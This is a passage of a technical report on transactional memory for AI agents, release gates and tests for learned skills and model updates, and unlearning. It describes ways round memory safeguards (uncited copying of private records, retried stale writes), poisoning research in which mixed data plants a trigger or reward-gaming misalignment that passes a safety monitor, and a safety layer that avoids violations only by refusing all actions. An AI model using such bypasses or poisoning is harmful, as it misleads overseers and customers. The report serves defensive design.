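An agent can read the store at five levels. A raw read shows everything, including drafts. A committed read hides other agents' drafts, and a verified read is the next level up. A causally stable read also hides records whose sources are about to be withdrawn, and an action-safe read shows only action-safe records. The operator sets the level by rating each task as low, medium, high or external-action risk. The agent cannot change the rating, so an attacker can't get looser rules by manipulating the agent.

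When an agent asks to commit a draft, MemTX runs four checks in order.

1. Evidence: the writer's confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source's authority is at least 0.9. User input and highly trusted tools are in that top band.
2. Validity: the current time must fall within the period in which the record applies.
3. Conflict: MemTX looks for a different value for the same attribute of the same thing. If a rival value committed after the agent's snapshot, MemTX rejects the draft as a stale late write, however authoritative its source. Otherwise the more authoritative source wins, and a tie between different sources goes to the user. The same check rejects drafts based on revoked records, and shared drafts based on private ones.
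4. Dependencies: MemTX rejects the draft if anything it derives from, however far back, is awaiting withdrawal.

The shop's false refund rule could pass all four checks. If the shop has rated its lookup tool as highly trusted, the evidence check lets the rule through at any level of confidence. The rule has no expiry date or withdrawn sources, so it passes those checks too. The conflict check would catch it only if the current policy were already in memory, filed under the same thing and attribute, and rated as more authoritative than the tool. An operator using MemTX should therefore load the official policies into the store first and give them the highest authority.

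The numerical thresholds mattered little. In scripted runs without a model, lowering the confidence threshold from 0.6 to 0.3 changed no safety result. Removing the evidence check only increased the number of disputes the conflict check settled in the main tests, from 117 to 130.

### The gate and the repair

MemTX also controls tools with irreversible effects, such as refunds and outgoing emails. Before each call to such a tool, it checks for drafts outside the agent's snapshot, including any the agent itself has written since the snapshot was taken. If it finds one, it blocks the call and gives the reason. The refund on order 841 has to wait until the agent commits or drops the belief behind it.

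For tasks rated external-action, the snapshot must also contain at least one action-safe record, but that record need not relate to the refund. An action-safe note about delivery times would be enough.

If a committed belief later proves wrong, MemTX follows the recorded links to everything derived from it. What it does next depends on the type of record:

- It revokes beliefs.
- It quarantines summaries, profiles, index entries and shared copies, so that agents can rebuild them from sources that still stand.
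- For a reversible tool action, it logs that someone must compensate for it.
- It lists an irreversible tool action as a leaked effect.

MemTX does not carry out the compensation. It also gives each tool a fixed label of reversible or irreversible, although reversibility can change over time. For example, a shop can often cancel a refund until the payment settles.

The developers checked this behaviour with a program that enumerated 5,530,160 possible states of the protocol, and found no violation of its rules for the gate and the repair. The enumeration was limited to four records, three simultaneous transactions and sequences of ten steps, with two of the four risk ratings and two of the six record types. A separate test ran ten thousand random sequences across all the ratings and types. The checking exposed a bug in which aborting a transaction failed to trigger a repair. The results show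 only that the protocol follows its own rules within those limits.

### What the MemTX tests found

No existing benchmark covered these failures, so the developers wrote their own. The main set has 90 cases, 60 of them traps and 30 ordinary tasks that a system should allow. The traps cover polluted tool results, stale late writes, dirty reads, contradictions, leaks of private information and failures to clean up after a withdrawal. A second set of 56 hardened cases combines these problems. Both sets include ordinary tasks so that a system can't score well by blocking everything.

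The developers also used each system's committed beliefs in 24 refund episodes. They counted harm whenever an agent took an irreversible action based on a wrong value.

They compared MemTX with eight rivals on five language models. Five rivals were their own versions of published designs, including TOKI, Khan's Verified Concurrency, and Cordon, a system for controlling the effects of tools. The other three were versions of these designs with one MemTX feature added. The table gives the best rival score in each test, so different cells may show different rivals.

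| Model | Main cases passed: MemTX / best rival | Hardened cases passed: MemTX / best rival | Episodes with harm: MemTX / best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% / 82.2% | 87.5% / 67.9% | 0% / 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1% / 67.8% | 51.8% / 44.6% | 0% / 12.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4% / 83.3% | 89.3% / 73.2% | 0% / 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2% / 81.1% | 91.1% / 67.9% | 0% / 25.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% / 77.8% | 92.9% / 76.8% | 0% / 25.0% |

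On GPT-5.5, the strongest of the five models, MemTX finished two cases behind a version of Cordon that could also withdraw beliefs and anything derived from them, but the difference is not statistically significant. That version of Cordon completed only half of the 24 refund episodes and caused harm in 6, while MemTX completed all 24 without harm. None of the rival systems caused less harm on GPT-5.5 than on the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

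Rejecting bad entries is not enough to prevent harm. On GPT-5.5, TOKI rejected 96.7% of the values it should have, compared with 92.2% for MemTX, yet it caused harm in half of the refund episodes. TOKI settles contradictions when an agent writes to memory, but it does not hold back tools or repair what a withdrawn belief has influenced. Khan's design also caused harm in half the episodes on that model. It can detect that two values differ and cancel work that depended on an aborted operation, but it does not determine which value to believe.

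The design of these tests favours MemTX. Its developers chose the failures, wrote the cases and programmed most of the rival systems themselves, although they also ran one rival, MemState, from its original code as a check. They built each hardened family around one part of the protocol, so a system without that part was bound to fail there. The scores are good evidence that each part works, but weak evidence of how MemTX would compare with a rival tuned for a real shop by the rival's own developers.

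The tests with language models also left out the strictest version of the gate, because they used only low and medium risk ratings. In a separate experiment, the developers rated every task as external-action. When the store already held action-safe records, results barely changed on the four models that had handled the hardened cases. With a new store, MemTX lost 13 to 17 of the 56 hardened cases, often because agents could not see legitimate beliefs that nobody had yet promoted.

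### Two ways past the checks

MemTX reports two failures that affected every system in the comparison. In one, an agent reads a private record and retypes its contents into a shared summary without listing the record as a source. Every system failed every case of this kind, on every model. MemTX blocks private information from entering a shared record only when the agent declares the private record as a source.

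Repair also fails when a record doesn't cite the record it came from. If the support agent restates the false refund rule in a guide for colleagues without citing it, the guide stays in use after the shop revokes the rule. The shop could catch such copies by assuming that each new record derives from everything the agent has read during the task, but this would also quarantine many harmless notes.

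The other failure can occur when an agent retries a write that MemTX correctly rejected. The support agent tries to save the old returns policy, and MemTX rejects it because a correction has been committed since the agent's snapshot. The agent retries in a new transaction, whose snapshot includes the correction, so MemTX no longer treats the old policy as late and instead compares the authority of the two sources. If the old policy came from the more authoritative source, MemTX accepts it. On three of the five models, no system rejected any of these retried writes, though MemTX rejected them all on GPT-5.5.

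A possible remedy is to make every retry keep the time when the agent first observed the fact. The old policy would then still count as older than the correction, even on the tenth attempt. Nobody appears to have tested this in MemTX, and an agent could bypass it by presenting the old policy as a new observation.

A third gap is that a gate that inspects memory can't stop an agent from acting on something it has only just read. The shop's agent paid the first refund immediately after the faulty lookup, before it had written anything to memory. MemTX had similar trouble, passing only 60% of the hardened cases in which a polluted tool result led to an irreversible action before any commit.

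### MemTxn and the cited source

MemTxn looks more closely at where an entry came from. In the design by Cui and colleagues, every proposed memory must include a quotation from its source. MemTxn first confirms that the quotation really appears there. It then checks that every word of the new value appears in the quotation in the same order, a condition it calls ordered support:

T(v) ⪯ T(e)

Here T(v) is the sequence of words in the value, T(e) is the sequence of words in the quoted evidence, and ⪯ means the evidence contains the value's words in the same order, possibly with others in between. For the source text "returns within 30 days", MemTxn accepts "30 days" and rejects "60 days". It also rejects "not within 30 days", because the source has no "not".

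Cui and colleagues tested the rule on 60 valid and 179 invalid entries, drawn from 12 source items held out from development. MemTxn accepted all the valid entries and none of the invalid ones. A Qwen language model judging the same entries accepted 72 invalid ones and rejected 3 valid ones, and a hybrid gate accepted 49 invalid ones and rejected 3 valid ones.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the researchers made the invalid entries by inserting a negation, changing the word order or substituting words from outside the source, which are exactly the changes the rule detects. They did not test deletions. As defined, the rule would accept "opened goods qualify for refunds" from a source that says "opened goods do not qualify for refunds", because the remaining words all appear in the source in the same order.

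The rule also doesn't check whether the source is true, so an accurate copy of the shop's outdated record would pass. A correct lesson in the agent's own words would often fail, because few sources contain its wording. Ordered support suits facts such as dates and limits better than the general rules an agent learns from experience.

When two accepted entries conflict, MemTxn shows the model the later one. For example, one test question is about the citizenship of Cédric Klapisch, a French film director. An earlier entry lists France and a later one lists Malaysia. MemTxn selects Malaysia and receives full marks, because the benchmark defines the latest statement as correct. It scored between 17 and 24 points higher than ordinary retrieval on five representative models, which shows that it follows updates well. But in the shop, an outdated entry that was written late could be selected in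 the same way.

### Restoring the whole store

The other half of MemTxn handles faults that damage several entries at once. It keeps every version of a memory and a map that links each fact to the version in use. Before an update, it saves the whole map to disk with a note that an update is in progress.

Suppose the update was meant to change the returns policy, the refund limit and the index, but failed after changing two of them. MemTxn closes and reopens the database so that it reads what reached the disk. If the map has changed or points to a missing version, MemTxn restores the saved map in one transaction, then reopens the database again and checks the result. It can do this without identifying which entries the fault affected.

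Cui and colleagues tested this on memories from 68 benchmark histories and conversations. In the hardest setting, with 64 facts in use and faults affecting 16 of them, MemTxn recovered the complete map in all 272 runs. A simpler method that restored only the fact the update was meant to change failed in all 136 runs where the fault had left other entries inconsistent.

Restoring the old map works well after a crash or a half-finished write, but it is a poor way to remove a lesson that turns out to be false weeks later, because it also discards everything learned since. It helps only if the shop notices the error quickly, and MemTxn relies on something else to detect it. Cui and colleagues also do not cover simultaneous updates, repeated faults or damage to the saved map, so a shop with several agents would still need the isolation described earlier.

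### Strictness and delay

In scripted runs of the main cases, letting agents see each other's drafts reduced MemTX's success rate from 80.0% to 68.9%. Committed reads, which hide drafts, removed all the dirty reads, and none of the three stricter levels improved the result. The cases were short, with at most three agents and four turns, so a busy store might still benefit from stricter levels. Committed reads are a reasonable place for a designer to start, because hiding drafts adds little overhead and prevents the most obvious damage.

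The delay from database work is usually small compared with the time a model takes to respond. Qiu and Chen also repaired Hindsight, a memory service whose searches used several database connections, by making all the connections read one snapshot. The 95th-percentile search time rose from 19 to 29 milliseconds.

In Cognee, the choice between the two repairs, a lock and a check for crossed updates, depends on whether fast updates or fast searches matter more. During bursts of updates, the slowest updates were 109 milliseconds faster with the check than with the lock, but the slowest searches were 290 milliseconds slower. The lock would probably be better for an agent talking to a customer, while the check might be better for a service that mainly takes in new documents.

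Rerunning a model costs more. Khan found that when the system discarded stale work and started again, the percentage of extra text models had to process was about 1.08 times the percentage of attempts that failed. If one attempt in ten fails, models process about 11% more text. Locking avoids this repeated work but keeps other agents waiting while a model runs. In a test where three agents handled the same ticket, locking made a session cost about 1.6 times as much with GPT-4o and more than twice as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Discarding and repeating work is therefore the better default when agents seldom touch the same records, while locking makes more sense when they constantly do.

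MemTX's gate could become a bottleneck in a busier shop. As described, it blocks an irreversible action while any draft outside the agent's snapshot is open, even one about an unrelated order. This rarely matters with two or three agents, and MemTX allowed between 93% and 98% of legitimate actions in the main tests. But if fifty agents were constantly drafting notes, some draft would nearly always be open. The shop would need to limit the gate to drafts about the same customer, order or policy, which would work only if agents labelled their notes correctly.

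### Rules or a model as judge

Fixed rules give the same result every time and need very little computation, but they can compare only information that someone has put into a matching format. A language model can detect that "we take back unsealed boxes" contradicts "opened goods do not qualify", but it may give a different result when run again.

Wang calculated that if a judge chooses one answer with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, two separate runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). A judge that chooses the right answer 90% of the time would give different answers in 18% of pairs. In tests with a real model, systems that reran the judge each time gave different verdicts in roughly 17% to 20% of pairs. A system that saved the first verdict and reused it gave the same verdict in all 245 pairs.

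Because the verdict is saved, the shop can rebuild its memory from the log after a crash and get the same beliefs as before. An auditor can also see why the judge chose each one. TOKI keeps the losing claim in a separate audit record, so someone can restore it if the judge was wrong. Keeping these records does not make the original verdict more accurate. On 50 questions about long conversations, TOKI answered no more accurately than three existing memory systems, though the test was too small to detect a modest difference.

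The shop could sensibly use rules to settle dates, amounts and permissions, and a model to look for contradictions between a new lesson and the written policy. A person could then review any lesson that would increase what the agent may pay out. MemTxn's model judge accepted 40% of the invalid entries, which is a good reason not to leave the last step to a model.

### Using today's lesson today

Isolation has a particular drawback for an agent that is supposed to learn on the job, because it delays the use of what the agent learns. Suppose a courier goes on strike in the morning and the support agent works out which parcels are affected. If this information waits overnight for review, the other agents will give customers wrong delivery dates all day.

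The shop can allow limited use of the lesson before it is checked. The agent that wrote it can use it within its own task, for example to ask the customer better questions or draft a reply for a colleague to approve. MemTX allows this because it does not gate reversible tools. Other agents could receive the lesson marked as unconfirmed, with no permission to base a payment on it. That would be a deliberate dirty read, so the shop would have to record which agents used the lesson in case it proved false.

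The shop could also set the waiting time by how hard a mistake would be to correct. A new rule to withhold refunds on opened goods could take effect at once, because the shop can still pay a customer it wrongly turned down. If the new rule grants those refunds instead, it should wait until someone checks the policy, because the shop may never get the money back.

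## Testing and releasing learned skills and model updates

The shop can check a new memory by comparing one sentence with its returns policy. It can't check a change to an adapter or the base weights by reading it, and even a readable procedure can affect conversations its writer never considered, so the shop has to test these updates by running the agent and measuring what it does. A release gate is the series of tests and decisions that a finished update must pass before the shop uses it with every customer. In the saga described earlier, the gate sets the conditions for moving on from T₃ to T₆.

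### The gate in order

1. Freeze the candidate. The shop stops the new version from learning and saves its files, settings and prompts under a version number. A test result applies only to the exact version that took the test.
2. Test it on held-out tasks, meaning tasks that no version has trained on. The candidate, the current version and a fixed older version all attempt the same ones.
3. Send it a little traffic. Software engineers call this a canary release. The shop might give the candidate a random 5% of new conversations and compare them with those the current version handles on the same days.
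4. Switch all new conversations to the candidate.
5. Watch the results against limits set before the switch.
6. Revert if a result crosses its limit, by sending new conversations back to the old version.

The marking in step 2 is the most important part of this list. A gate that counted resolved conversations would let the false refund rule through, so someone has to mark the answers against the current returns policy, and some of the tasks have to involve opened goods. Conversations that arrive after the freeze make good tasks because they cannot be in the candidate's training data.

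Reverting a learned component is less certain to work than reverting an ordinary program. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* that an old version's competence depends on surroundings that may have changed since its training. If the shop shortened its returns period last week, last month's model may still quote the old one. If the shop runs its older versions through step 2 each time, it has a recent result for each one it might restore.

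### How many trials a comparison needs

An ordinary function gives the same output for the same input, so one failed test proves a fault. An agent may handle a refund correctly nine times and get it wrong the tenth. The gate therefore has to estimate how often each version succeeds, and the estimate could be off by chance. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing agents after changes, gives a standard formula for the number of trials:

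n = (z_α + z_β)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of trials for each version, p₁ is the old success rate, and p₂ is the lower rate the shop wants to detect. The value z_α sets the risk of a false alarm, and z_β sets the chance of detecting a real drop.

Suppose the current version succeeds 90% of the time and the shop wants to detect a fall to 87%. It uses a one-sided test, accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and wants an 80% chance of catching the fall. The two z values are then 1.645 and 0.842, and the square of their sum is about 6.18. The bracketed term is 0.09 + 0.1131 = 0.2031, and the square of the difference in success rates is 0.0009. The shop therefore needs about 1,400 trials of each version. With only 30 trials each, it could reliably detect only a fall to about 64% or lower.

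This test also approves almost every candidate when a team runs very few trials, because so few trials rarely reveal a fall in the success rate. Bhardwaj addresses this by adding a third verdict, inconclusive, to pass and fail. A stricter gate refuses the candidate unless the trials show that its success rate is no more than three percentage points below the current version's, so too little testing leads to refusal. If both versions have a true success rate of 90%, showing this takes about 1,240 trials of each.

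The cost of testing depends on the task. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so the 2,800 runs for one comparison would cost $14,000 to $42,000. His own experiments used simpler tasks, and all 7,605 trials cost $227, or about three cents per trial. Sequential testing, which checks the evidence as it arrives and stops once the answer is clear, reduced the number of trials by 78%.

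A canary release collects evidence slowly. If the shop has 1,000 conversations a day and sends 5% of them to the candidate, the candidate handles 50. Detecting a three-point fall takes about 810 candidate conversations, or more than two weeks, even with the current version's 950 a day for comparison. A canary release of a day or two can reveal only large faults, so the shop should also limit what the candidate may pay out during that time.

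An overall success rate can hide a serious fault in a rare kind of conversation. If opened goods come up in 2% of conversations, an agent that mishandles all of them loses at most two percentage points overall, and a test of 1,400 trials would miss a drop of that size about half the time. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and testing business agents, therefore reports results for each scenario separately. It runs each test case three to five times and counts the case as passed only if every run succeeds. An agent that gets a case right 90% of the time passes all five runs only 59% of the time. After an incident, the team writes a test case that reproduces it and keeps the case for all later releases. The shop's team would add a case for the customer with the opened box.

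### Small losses that add up

If each of twenty updates lowers an agent's success rate by half a percentage point, the rate falls from 90% to 80%. Each update would still pass a 1,400-trial test against the previous version about 89% of the time. Reliably detecting a single half-point loss would take about 45,000 trials for each version.

Comparing the candidate with a fixed older version makes the loss much easier to detect. After six of these updates, the total loss is three points, which a test of 1,400 trials will detect four times out of five. About 155 trials are enough to detect the full ten-point loss.

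Drug regulators call this kind of drift bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for a diagnostic program judged on two measures, the share of ill patients it detects and the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version could be approved if it was up to five percentage points worse on one measure but better on the other. The simulated manufacturer proposed versions that each lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between the two. When the rule compared each version only with the latest approved one, both measures ended well below where they had started.

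Comparing new versions only with the original has a different weakness. A program that has improved a great deal can lose all its gains and still pass. In a simulation where the proposed versions improved and then alternately declined and improved, this rule did little better than approving every version.

Feng and colleagues controlled the drift by comparing each candidate with every version approved so far. They also set an error budget, the permitted risk of a bad approval, for the whole series of tests. Each test uses part of the budget, and that part becomes available again once the test is old enough. Testing against only the current version and one fixed older version approximates the full comparison with fewer comparisons. The shop should replace the fixed version only when a newer one has proved clearly better, as one of Feng and colleagues' policies does when choosing its benchmarks.

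The guarantee holds only while the population stays the same, but a shop's customers in December, for example, differ from those in June. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) aims to remove this limit. Running every version on the same recent tasks at least prevents a change in customers from being mistaken for a change in the agent.

### A gate and a rollback rule, measured on robots

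Qin and colleagues tested a gate and an automatic rollback rule on learned skills. Two simulated robot arms practised putting a peg into a hole. Four learned skill modules took turns controlling the arms, and all four were trained further in each of 13 rounds. The researchers ran the experiment with four random seeds. In rounds 5, 8 and 11 of each run, they replaced the newly trained modules with damaged ones, made by adding random noise to the weights. This gave them 12 known regressions on which to test each release rule.

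The gate ran the candidate and the current version for 30 new episodes each. It promoted the candidate if its average reward (the simulator's score for task progress) was no more than 10% below the current version's. The rollback rule promoted every candidate, then restored the previous version if reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

| Release rule | Damaged versions | Average fall in reward in the damaged rounds | Cost |
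|---|---|---|---|
| Promote everything | All 12 went into use | 14.5% | No extra testing |
| Gate | 12 of 12 stopped | None | 22.5% of undamaged candidates refused; 60 test episodes a round |
| Promote, then roll back | 9 of 12 caught after release | 17.6% | The fall happens before the rule can react |

The gate's perfect score is the least informative number in the table because, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge, their calibration nearly guaranteed it. They chose the amount of noise so that a damaged version would lose far more than the gate's 10% limit, and the measured losses ran from 16.0% to 36.4%. The result shows that the mechanism works on obvious damage, but leaves open how it would do on a loss of 11%.

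The 22.5% refusal rate is a better guide to how many updates a team would lose to a gate in practice. The rate was zero with two of the seeds, and 40% and 50% with the other two, so one team might lose no updates and another might lose half. Some of the refusals may have been correct. The researchers had not added noise to these candidates, but ordinary training can also make a skill worse, and nobody established which candidates had become worse.

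All three regressions that the rollback rule missed came from one seed. By the rule's measure, the drops were 6.0%, 9.5% and 13.4%, all within its 15% tolerance. The rule never fired without cause, but a team that adopted it would have to accept any loss below 15%. The researchers also tried adding less noise to the final versions, and the rule never fired at the lower settings.

Both rules compare a version only with recent ones, so both can miss a gradual decline. Three updates in a row that each lowered performance by just under 10% would pass the gate, but together they would lower it by about 27%. The median of the last three rounds would also fall as the agent got worse. The researchers tested the gate and the rollback rule separately, but the two could naturally be combined, with the gate screening updates first and the rollback rule handling bad ones that pass.

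In the same study, a safety layer meant to block dangerous movements removed 98% to 100% of violations on five of six tasks, but it did so mostly by cancelling the robot's actions altogether. The robot completed none of the six tasks. Similarly, an agent that refused every refund would score well on a test that counted only wrongful payments, so the shop's gate also has to include customers who are owed refunds.

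### Contracts built from a skill's history

Skills are easier to test than weights in one respect, because the shop can look up which tasks each skill has handled. Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Regression-Test*, turn that history into a contract, a set of tests that later versions of the skill must pass. Their system keeps up to 64 past runs for each skill, both successes and failures. A language model uses them to write eight tests with reworded inputs. The tests are of three kinds, illustrated here with the shop's returns procedure:

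- An outcome test checks the answer, for example that an unopened kettle returned in time qualifies for a refund.
- A trace test checks how the agent got there, for example that it looked up whether the box was open before paying.
- A negative test forbids something that went wrong in the past, such as refunding the same order twice.

Each test is labelled "critical" or "warning". Ordinary code determines the result where possible. Otherwise, the result is the majority of five language-model votes.

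A candidate that passes every test becomes the new version. If critical failures make up more than half of all the tests, the system rejects the candidate and keeps the old version. Otherwise, it sends the failed inputs, the expected behaviour and the actual behaviour back to the program that proposed the update, which gets up to three attempts at a repair. The tests stay frozen throughout. Of the repaired versions that passed frozen tests, 9% still damaged older abilities, compared with 24% when a model wrote new tests to suit each candidate.

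Yi and colleagues added the contracts to four systems that update their own skills, and ran each on three benchmarks. Accuracy on old tasks was 8.3 to 11.4 points higher than without contracts, while accuracy on new tasks was 0.8 to 1.5 points lower. The contracts added about 14% to running time at the default setting. The system committed 75.3% of proposals immediately, sent 16.9% to repair and rejected 7.8% outright. Including proposals whose repairs failed, it rejected 12.0%.

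In a separate audit of 600 prepared updates, half of them harmful, the contracts blocked 8% of the harmless updates and missed 11% of the harmful ones. This gives an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 means no errors of either kind. The score was 0.85 on 150 updates that the systems themselves had proposed. The tests also helped people judge updates. Eighteen graduate students were correct 54.8% of the time when they saw only what had changed, and 84.6% when they also saw the tests.

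The system would not test the false refund rule when it first becomes a returns procedure at T₃, because the procedure is a new skill with no history and the system admits new skills without testing them. After that, the contract could block a correction by counting the wrongful refunds as successes. When Yi and colleagues recorded faulty outputs as verified history for 60 skills and then proposed the correct fixes, the contracts blocked 31% of the fixes. Dropping any test that contradicted a known correct answer reduced this to 8%, but someone has to supply the correct answer. The shop should therefore write its own tests from the returns policy and apply them to new skills as well.

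Contracts are least accurate where mistakes do the most harm. The tests run in a copy of the environment that the system resets each time, and the contracts' F1 score dropped to 0.74 for effects that persist from one call to the next and to 0.61 for irreversible actions.

### Switching every part together

An agent's behaviour depends on its weights, adapters, prompts, memory and search indexes together. If the shop changes one without updating the others, it can run a combination that has never been tested.

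| Mixture | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| New base weights with an old adapter | The adapter's BA was fitted to the old W, and the server now adds it to different numbers |
| New search model with an old index | The two represent text by different numbers, so searches return the wrong notes without any error message |
| New weights with an old prompt | An instruction that corrected an old fault now overcorrects |
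| New memory format with an old model | The old model misreads what the new one wrote |

A release record that lists the exact version of every part would solve this. The single database entry suggested earlier for consolidation can point to this record, so that changing the entry switches every part at once. The system should read the entry when a conversation starts and use that release until the conversation ends. This is still a proposal, since Qin and colleagues switched only skill modules and Yi and colleagues did not change the model's weights.

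Memory causes the most trouble because both releases write to it during a canary, and the old one must still be able to read it after a revert. If the new release stores refund limits in cents, it saves a $50 limit as 5000, which the old release reads as $5,000. Yi and colleagues tested a similar fault by changing how one skill stored data that another skill read. When each edit had to pass only its own skill's contract, both skills broke in 10.4% of cases. A joint test reduced this to 5.6%, but it caught only 53% of the failures that the separate contracts had missed, partly because some appeared only when the skills wrote and read in a particular order.

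Database teams usually avoid this by spreading a format change over several releases. The first release can read both formats but still writes the old one. The next writes the new one, and a later release drops the old format after the team has converted the remaining records. Once records in the new format exist, the team can revert only to a version that can read them.

A task that is half done at the switch causes a different problem. For example, the old version may have promised a customer $50 and be waiting for a manager's approval. If the new version takes over, it may have no record of the promise, or it may start the procedure over and request a second payment. The shop can prevent this by keeping each task on the version that began it, but then it has to keep the old version running until its last task ends. If the shop is switching because the old version pays refunds it shouldn't,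 it has to pause those tasks instead and have someone decide each one.

### Updates that pass separately and fail together

Separate approval can also fail when two skills share code. Yi and colleagues made 180 edits to pairs of skills that relied on the same helper program. When each skill was tested only against its own contract, 8.9% of the edits left both skills broken. A joint test of the shared helper reduced this to 3.1% and caught 71% of the failures that the separate tests had missed. When five skills changed together, a joint test caught only 52%.

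Some training data can change a model's behavior only when mixed with other data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered 72.0% of ordinary questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, and none when it did not. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, so longer training does not explain the change.

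The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading test under a prompt that asked it to. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt. When 80% of the training examples were clean ones under a normal prompt, the rate under the gaming prompt rose to 15.7%, while the rate under the normal prompt stayed close to the untrained model's.

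Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so training can attribute the German to either, and it favours the task. The clean lists show the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Their formula for the share of the trait that the model learns is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

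where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean ones resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the name. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give 3%, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists gives 76%. The closeness to the measured results is weak evidence for the formula, since the researchers picked the constants themselves. The experiments are also limited to small models and to poisoned data made for the purpose.

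The shop could run into something similar by accident. Suppose the wrongful refunds all came through one online marketplace, whose messages carry a distinctive order number. A trial model trained only on the marketplace conversations might pass its tests. After the shop mixed in its ordinary conversations, the model might learn to refund opened goods only for marketplace customers, and tests without marketplace orders would not reveal the problem. Nobody has shown this happening in a business, but the shop can guard against it with little effort by including each source's distinctive features in its test tasks. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing data, though they have not tested this.

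A trained model needs testing even when its training data has been screened. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety monitor and still make a model misaligned.

Ten separately approved updates can form more than a thousand combinations, but the shop needs to test only the one it plans to release. If it later withdraws one of the ten, it must test the remaining nine together before releasing them, because nobody has tested that combination.

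## Undoing learning that has reached the weights

A bad update will sometimes pass the release gate, and by the time the shop notices, the model has usually learned other things on top of it. The shop then wants to remove the false refund rule and keep everything else. Before choosing a method, it needs a way to tell whether a removal has worked.

### What counts as undone

Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, studied how to undo a transaction after other transactions have read its results. They wanted to cancel the faulty transaction but keep the work of these dependants. Their test compares two histories that start from the same state S. In history X, the faulty transaction runs, then its dependants, then a compensating transaction. In history Y, only the dependants run. The compensation is sound if both histories end in the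 same state:

X(S) = Y(S)

Gray's mistaken deposit passes this test because additions give the same total in any order. Korth and colleagues prove more generally that a compensation is sound if each of its operations commutes with each of the dependants' operations, meaning that swapping their order never changes the result.

The rule no longer applies when a dependant makes a decision based on what it read. Suppose a flight has 100 seats, 95 of them booked, and the airline has refused 10 requests. One customer books the last five seats. Another asks for three, and the airline refuses. The first customer then cancels, which leaves 95 bookings and 11 refusals. Without the first booking, there would be 98 bookings and 10 refusals. The cancellation is therefore unsound, though most airlines would accept the result. Korth and colleagues also define weaker tests, in which the two final states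 need only share the properties that matter, such as having no more bookings than seats.

For a model, history Y is a model retrained from the same starting point on everything except the unwanted data. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, measure how far an unlearned model θᵤ is from a retrained model θᵣ by comparing their predictions on m test inputs:

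d(θᵤ, θᵣ) = (1/m) · Σᵢ ‖Pred(θᵤ, xᵢ) − Pred(θᵣ, xᵢ)‖²

The removal succeeds if d is no larger than a chosen tolerance. Like the airline, the shop could also use a weaker test, which might require the repaired model to refuse refunds on opened goods, pay the refunds customers are owed, and do about as well as a retrained model on everything else.

### Why subtracting the update fails

Suppose a model has a single weight w that starts at 0, and each update moves it halfway to a target. The refund rule has a target of 4, and a later, valid lesson has a target of 10. The first update moves w to 2, and the next moves it to 6. According to the shop's log, the refund rule added 2, so the shop subtracts 2 and gets 4. But if the model had been trained only on the valid lesson, w would be 5.

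The subtraction removes too much because the later lesson halved the rule's effect. That lesson turns any starting value w into w/2 + 5, so the 2 added by the rule contributes only 1 to the final 6, and subtracting 1 would have been correct. In a model with billions of weights, later training shrinks some parts of an earlier change, enlarges others and mixes them together, and an ordinary training log does not record by how much.

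The order of the updates also matters. If the model learns the valid lesson first, w goes to 5 and then to 4.5, instead of ending at 6. This is a problem for unlearning methods that use only the unwanted examples. The simplest of these is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make the unwanted answers less likely. In the example, each step could increase w's distance from the refund rule's target of 4 by half.

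| Order of learning | Before unlearning | After one step | After two steps | Retrained without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund rule, then valid lesson | 6 | 7 | 8.5 | 5 |
| Valid lesson, then refund rule | 4.5 | 4.75 | 5.125 | 5 |

The same procedure moves one model closer to the right answer and the other further away, and the gap between them grows by half at every step. Yu and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression with more weights than needed. If two models learn the same data in different orders, gradient ascent makes their predictions diverge exponentially, so after enough steps the two models can't both match the same retrained model.

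They found the same dependence on order in language models of 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets, placing a safety dataset in a different position each time, and then tried to unlearn the safety data. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the unwanted responses by 14.9 when the safety data came first, but by only 2.9 when it came last. The damage to the models' arithmetic also varied by more than 20% depending on the order.

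Unlearning was generally slowest when it immediately followed the lesson. The shop would therefore have the most trouble removing what the model learned last night, but that is also when it would lose the least by restoring a saved copy. The impossibility result does not cover methods that also use the data to be kept or prepare for deletion during training.

### Five methods compared

| Method | Steps | Main cost | What the shop loses | How to check |
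|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a snapshot | Load the weights saved before the bad update | Storage for a full copy of the weights | Everything learned since | The file's checksum matches the one recorded when it was saved |
| Detach an adapter | Unload the adapter file and serve the base model | Almost nothing | Every lesson in that adapter | The base weights' checksum is unchanged |
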